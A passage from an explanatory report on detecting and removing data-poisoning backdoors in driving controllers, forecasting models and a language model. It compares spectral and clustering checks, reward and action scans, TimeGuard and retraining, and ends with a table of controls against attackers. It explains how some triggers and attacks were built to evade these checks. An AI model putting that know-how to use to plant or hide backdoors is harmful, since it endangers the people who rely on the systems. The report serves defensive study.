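Activation clustering starts with the same recorded activity. The inspector reduces it to a few components and uses a standard algorithm to divide the examples into two clusters. For each example, let a be its average distance from the others in its own cluster and b its average distance from those in the other cluster. The silhouette score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all the examples. A score near 1 means that the clusters are clearly separate. If two clusters fit the suspect data much better than they fit clean data, one of them may contain the poisoned examples.

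In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang and colleagues tried the spectral and clustering methods on their own training data, about 1% of which was poisoned, and both failed. The spectral scores of the triggered examples fell within the range of the genuine ones, for both the crash and the traffic jam. In the clustering test, the silhouette score was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data, and the clusters did not separate the triggered examples from the others.

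Before poisoning the data, Wang and colleagues checked whether possible triggers would be outliers. They measured how far each one lay from average traffic, allowing for normal variation in speeds and gaps. On this scale, 99% of genuine examples lay within 26.98 of the average. The centre of the crash trigger was at 8.8 and the centre of the traffic-jam trigger at 15.48, so neither was an outlier.

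The test covered only one small simulated controller, and both methods were originally developed for classifiers. The defender also had the poisoned data. In the attack that Wang and colleagues describe, the user receives only the finished controller, so they could not use either method.

A simple safety rule might have done better against the crash attack. A rule that flagged every acceleration within 1.5 seconds of a collision, the limit used by the emergency brake described earlier, would find the examples in the middle of the crash trigger region. It would miss the traffic-jam examples, in which the car brakes about 12 metres behind a slightly slower one, because such braking looks like ordinary caution.

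### Scanning rewards and actions

A scan for rewards outside the normal range can expose *SleeperNets* but not the "inception" attack, which falsifies the recorded actions instead. A developer can also find altered rewards that look normal by recalculating each reward from the recorded speeds, gaps and collisions and checking for mismatches. The developer can then check that each action fits what happened next. If the log shows the car accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, its speed should rise by about 0.2 metres per second. If the speed fell by 0.3, the recorded action is probably false. The inception attack creates records like this when it changes braking to accelerating but keeps the outcome of braking.

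This comparison is less useful when an action takes time to have an effect, or when the attacker can also falsify the next observation. The scan must also read the same records as the learning algorithm. If an intruder or a malicious library edits the records in the computer's memory just before learning, a scan of the saved log will not detect the change.

### TimeGuard and false forecasts

Forecasting data needs its own checks because an attacker may poison only some of the time series, and a check that judges them all together may miss the poisoned ones. *BackTime*, the attack by Lin and colleagues, poisoned 30% of the series. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting and found that most helped little. Spectral signatures again had almost no effect.

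Their own method, TimeGuard, judges each series separately and decides which stretches of data the forecasting model may learn from. It begins with the stretches that pass two tests:

- Another model, trained to work backwards, can reconstruct the past from the future. A backdoor links the trigger to a later movement, but the reverse link is usually weaker.
- The stretch differs from its nearest neighbours. Poisoned stretches tend to resemble one another, because a successful backdoor needs a consistent pattern.

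TimeGuard then adds more data as training continues, up to half of the total. It favours stretches that the model predicts well but that differ from their neighbours. TimeGuard does not require anyone to supply data known to be clean.

The table shows the results against *BackTime*, averaged over three forecasting models. A larger distance from the attacker's pattern means a weaker backdoor.

| Dataset | Normal error, no defence | Normal error, TimeGuard | Distance from attacker's pattern, no defence | Distance from attacker's pattern, TimeGuard |
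|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.61 | 18.05 | 14.20 | 39.30 |
| Weather | 10.77 | 10.72 | 15.91 | 66.53 |
| ETTm1 (transformers) | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.44 |

TimeGuard protected well on the traffic data. Lin and colleagues had measured a distance of 35.62 for clean models on the same dataset, although they used different forecasting models and inputs without the trigger. On the transformer data, their figure for clean models was 2.58, so TimeGuard probably removed less than half of the backdoor's effect. It also raised the normal error there by 14%. The TimeGuard paper's abstract reports that clean performance stayed within 5%, which is true of the traffic result but not the transformer result.

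Nguyen and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat both of TimeGuard's tests. On the traffic data, TimeGuard still doubled the distance from the attacker's pattern, from 15.3 to 30.6. Training took 58% longer than normal, but the finished model was no slower.

The main experiments cover *BackTime* and two simpler kinds of trigger, but not TDBA, which delays the false movement. None of the three main datasets contains market prices. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble when the trigger and the false movement resemble common patterns, such as a steady rise. Share prices often rise steadily, so an attacker could choose that pattern, and removing every similar stretch would also remove genuine data.

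### Further training or a fresh start

A company that discovers poisoned data can train the existing controller further on trusted data, or discard it and train a new one from scratch. Further training costs less but often leaves part of the backdoor in place, as it did in *BACKDOORL*.

The newer studies found similar results. Souly and colleagues gave a language model at least 1,700 more training steps on clean text, and a trigger that made it switch from English to German weakened slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, so a developer could not predict how much further training would be enough. When Nguyen and colleagues used further training on trusted data with the traffic data, the distance to *BackTime*'s pattern rose only from 14.2 to 18.2. The method worked better against a fixed random trigger, where the distance rose from 17.8 to 30.9.

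Training from scratch removes any backdoor stored in the old weights, but the new controller will learn the same trigger if enough poisoned examples remain in the data. Removing most of them may be enough, since 100 poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor where 250 succeeded, but the company won't know how many it would take to create one in its own controller.

Restarting training has other drawbacks. If the trusted data contain few icy roads or market crashes, the new controller may handle those situations badly. The company must also repeat its safety tests, and the van maker would still depend on the laboratory's base model. For a controller that could injure someone, restarting still seems worthwhile when the company can identify and remove the poisoned source. Further training is better used as a temporary measure, with action limits in place.

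### Attacks that leave the data clean

Training-data controls cannot stop an attacker who edits the model's weights after training, as in InfrectroRL. A company could have a perfect record of every drive used for training and still install a backdoored controller.

A compromised component, such as the malicious buffer that Vyas and colleagues built, can also bypass the controls. The hashes of the stored dataset still match because the attacker never changes it.

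A training opponent that loses on purpose is even harder for data checks to catch, because the records are accurate. A filter would have to reject real victories that followed a pause, but ordinary opponents sometimes pause too. Developers would address the source of the problem by refusing downloaded opponents or by training against several from unrelated suppliers.

The table rates each control against each attacker and gives the reason or evidence for each rating. The ratings apply only if the company enforces the control. The last column covers attackers who alter the weights, compromise a component or supply a training partner.

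| Control | Someone changes data after review | Someone contributes poisoned data | An intruder edits records during training | The data stay clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hashed versions | Prevents: a changed file fails the check | Does not address: the hash covers the poisoned file | Does not address: the edit follows the check | Does not address: the files are unchanged |
| Restricted write access | Makes harder: the attacker needs an authorised account | Makes harder: fewer people can contribute | Makes harder: the intruder needs access to the run | Does not address: the attacker writes nothing to the dataset |
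| Contributor records | Makes harder: the record links the change to an account | Makes harder: the company can remove one person's data | Does not address: the edit bypasses the record | Does not address: no contributor altered the data |
| Reward and action scans | Makes harder: edits may not fit the rest of the log | Makes harder: false records may not fit together | Makes harder: reward limits cut *SleeperNets* to 1.5% on one task, but inception still worked on most | Does not address: the partner's rewards are real, and the other attacks can bypass the scan |
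| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Makes harder, for distinctive triggers only: both failed in *Stop-and-Go* | Makes harder, with the same limit and evidence | Does not address: they examine a stored dataset | Does not address: the stored data contain no poison |
| TimeGuard (forecasting only) | Makes harder: it examines the data at training time | Makes harder: it weakened *BackTime* on all three main datasets | Does not address: its tests cover forecasting data, not rewards | Does not address: it relies on finding poison in the data |
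| Further training on trusted data | Makes harder: the backdoor often survives in part | Makes harder: it only slightly weakened *BackTime* on traffic data | Makes harder: clean data rarely contain the trigger | Makes altered weights less reliable, though some triggers survive; does not address the other two |
| Training from scratch on trusted data | Prevents, if the trusted data are clean | Prevents, if the trusted data are clean | Prevents, if the intruder no longer has access | Prevents altered weights, because it discards them; does not address the other two |
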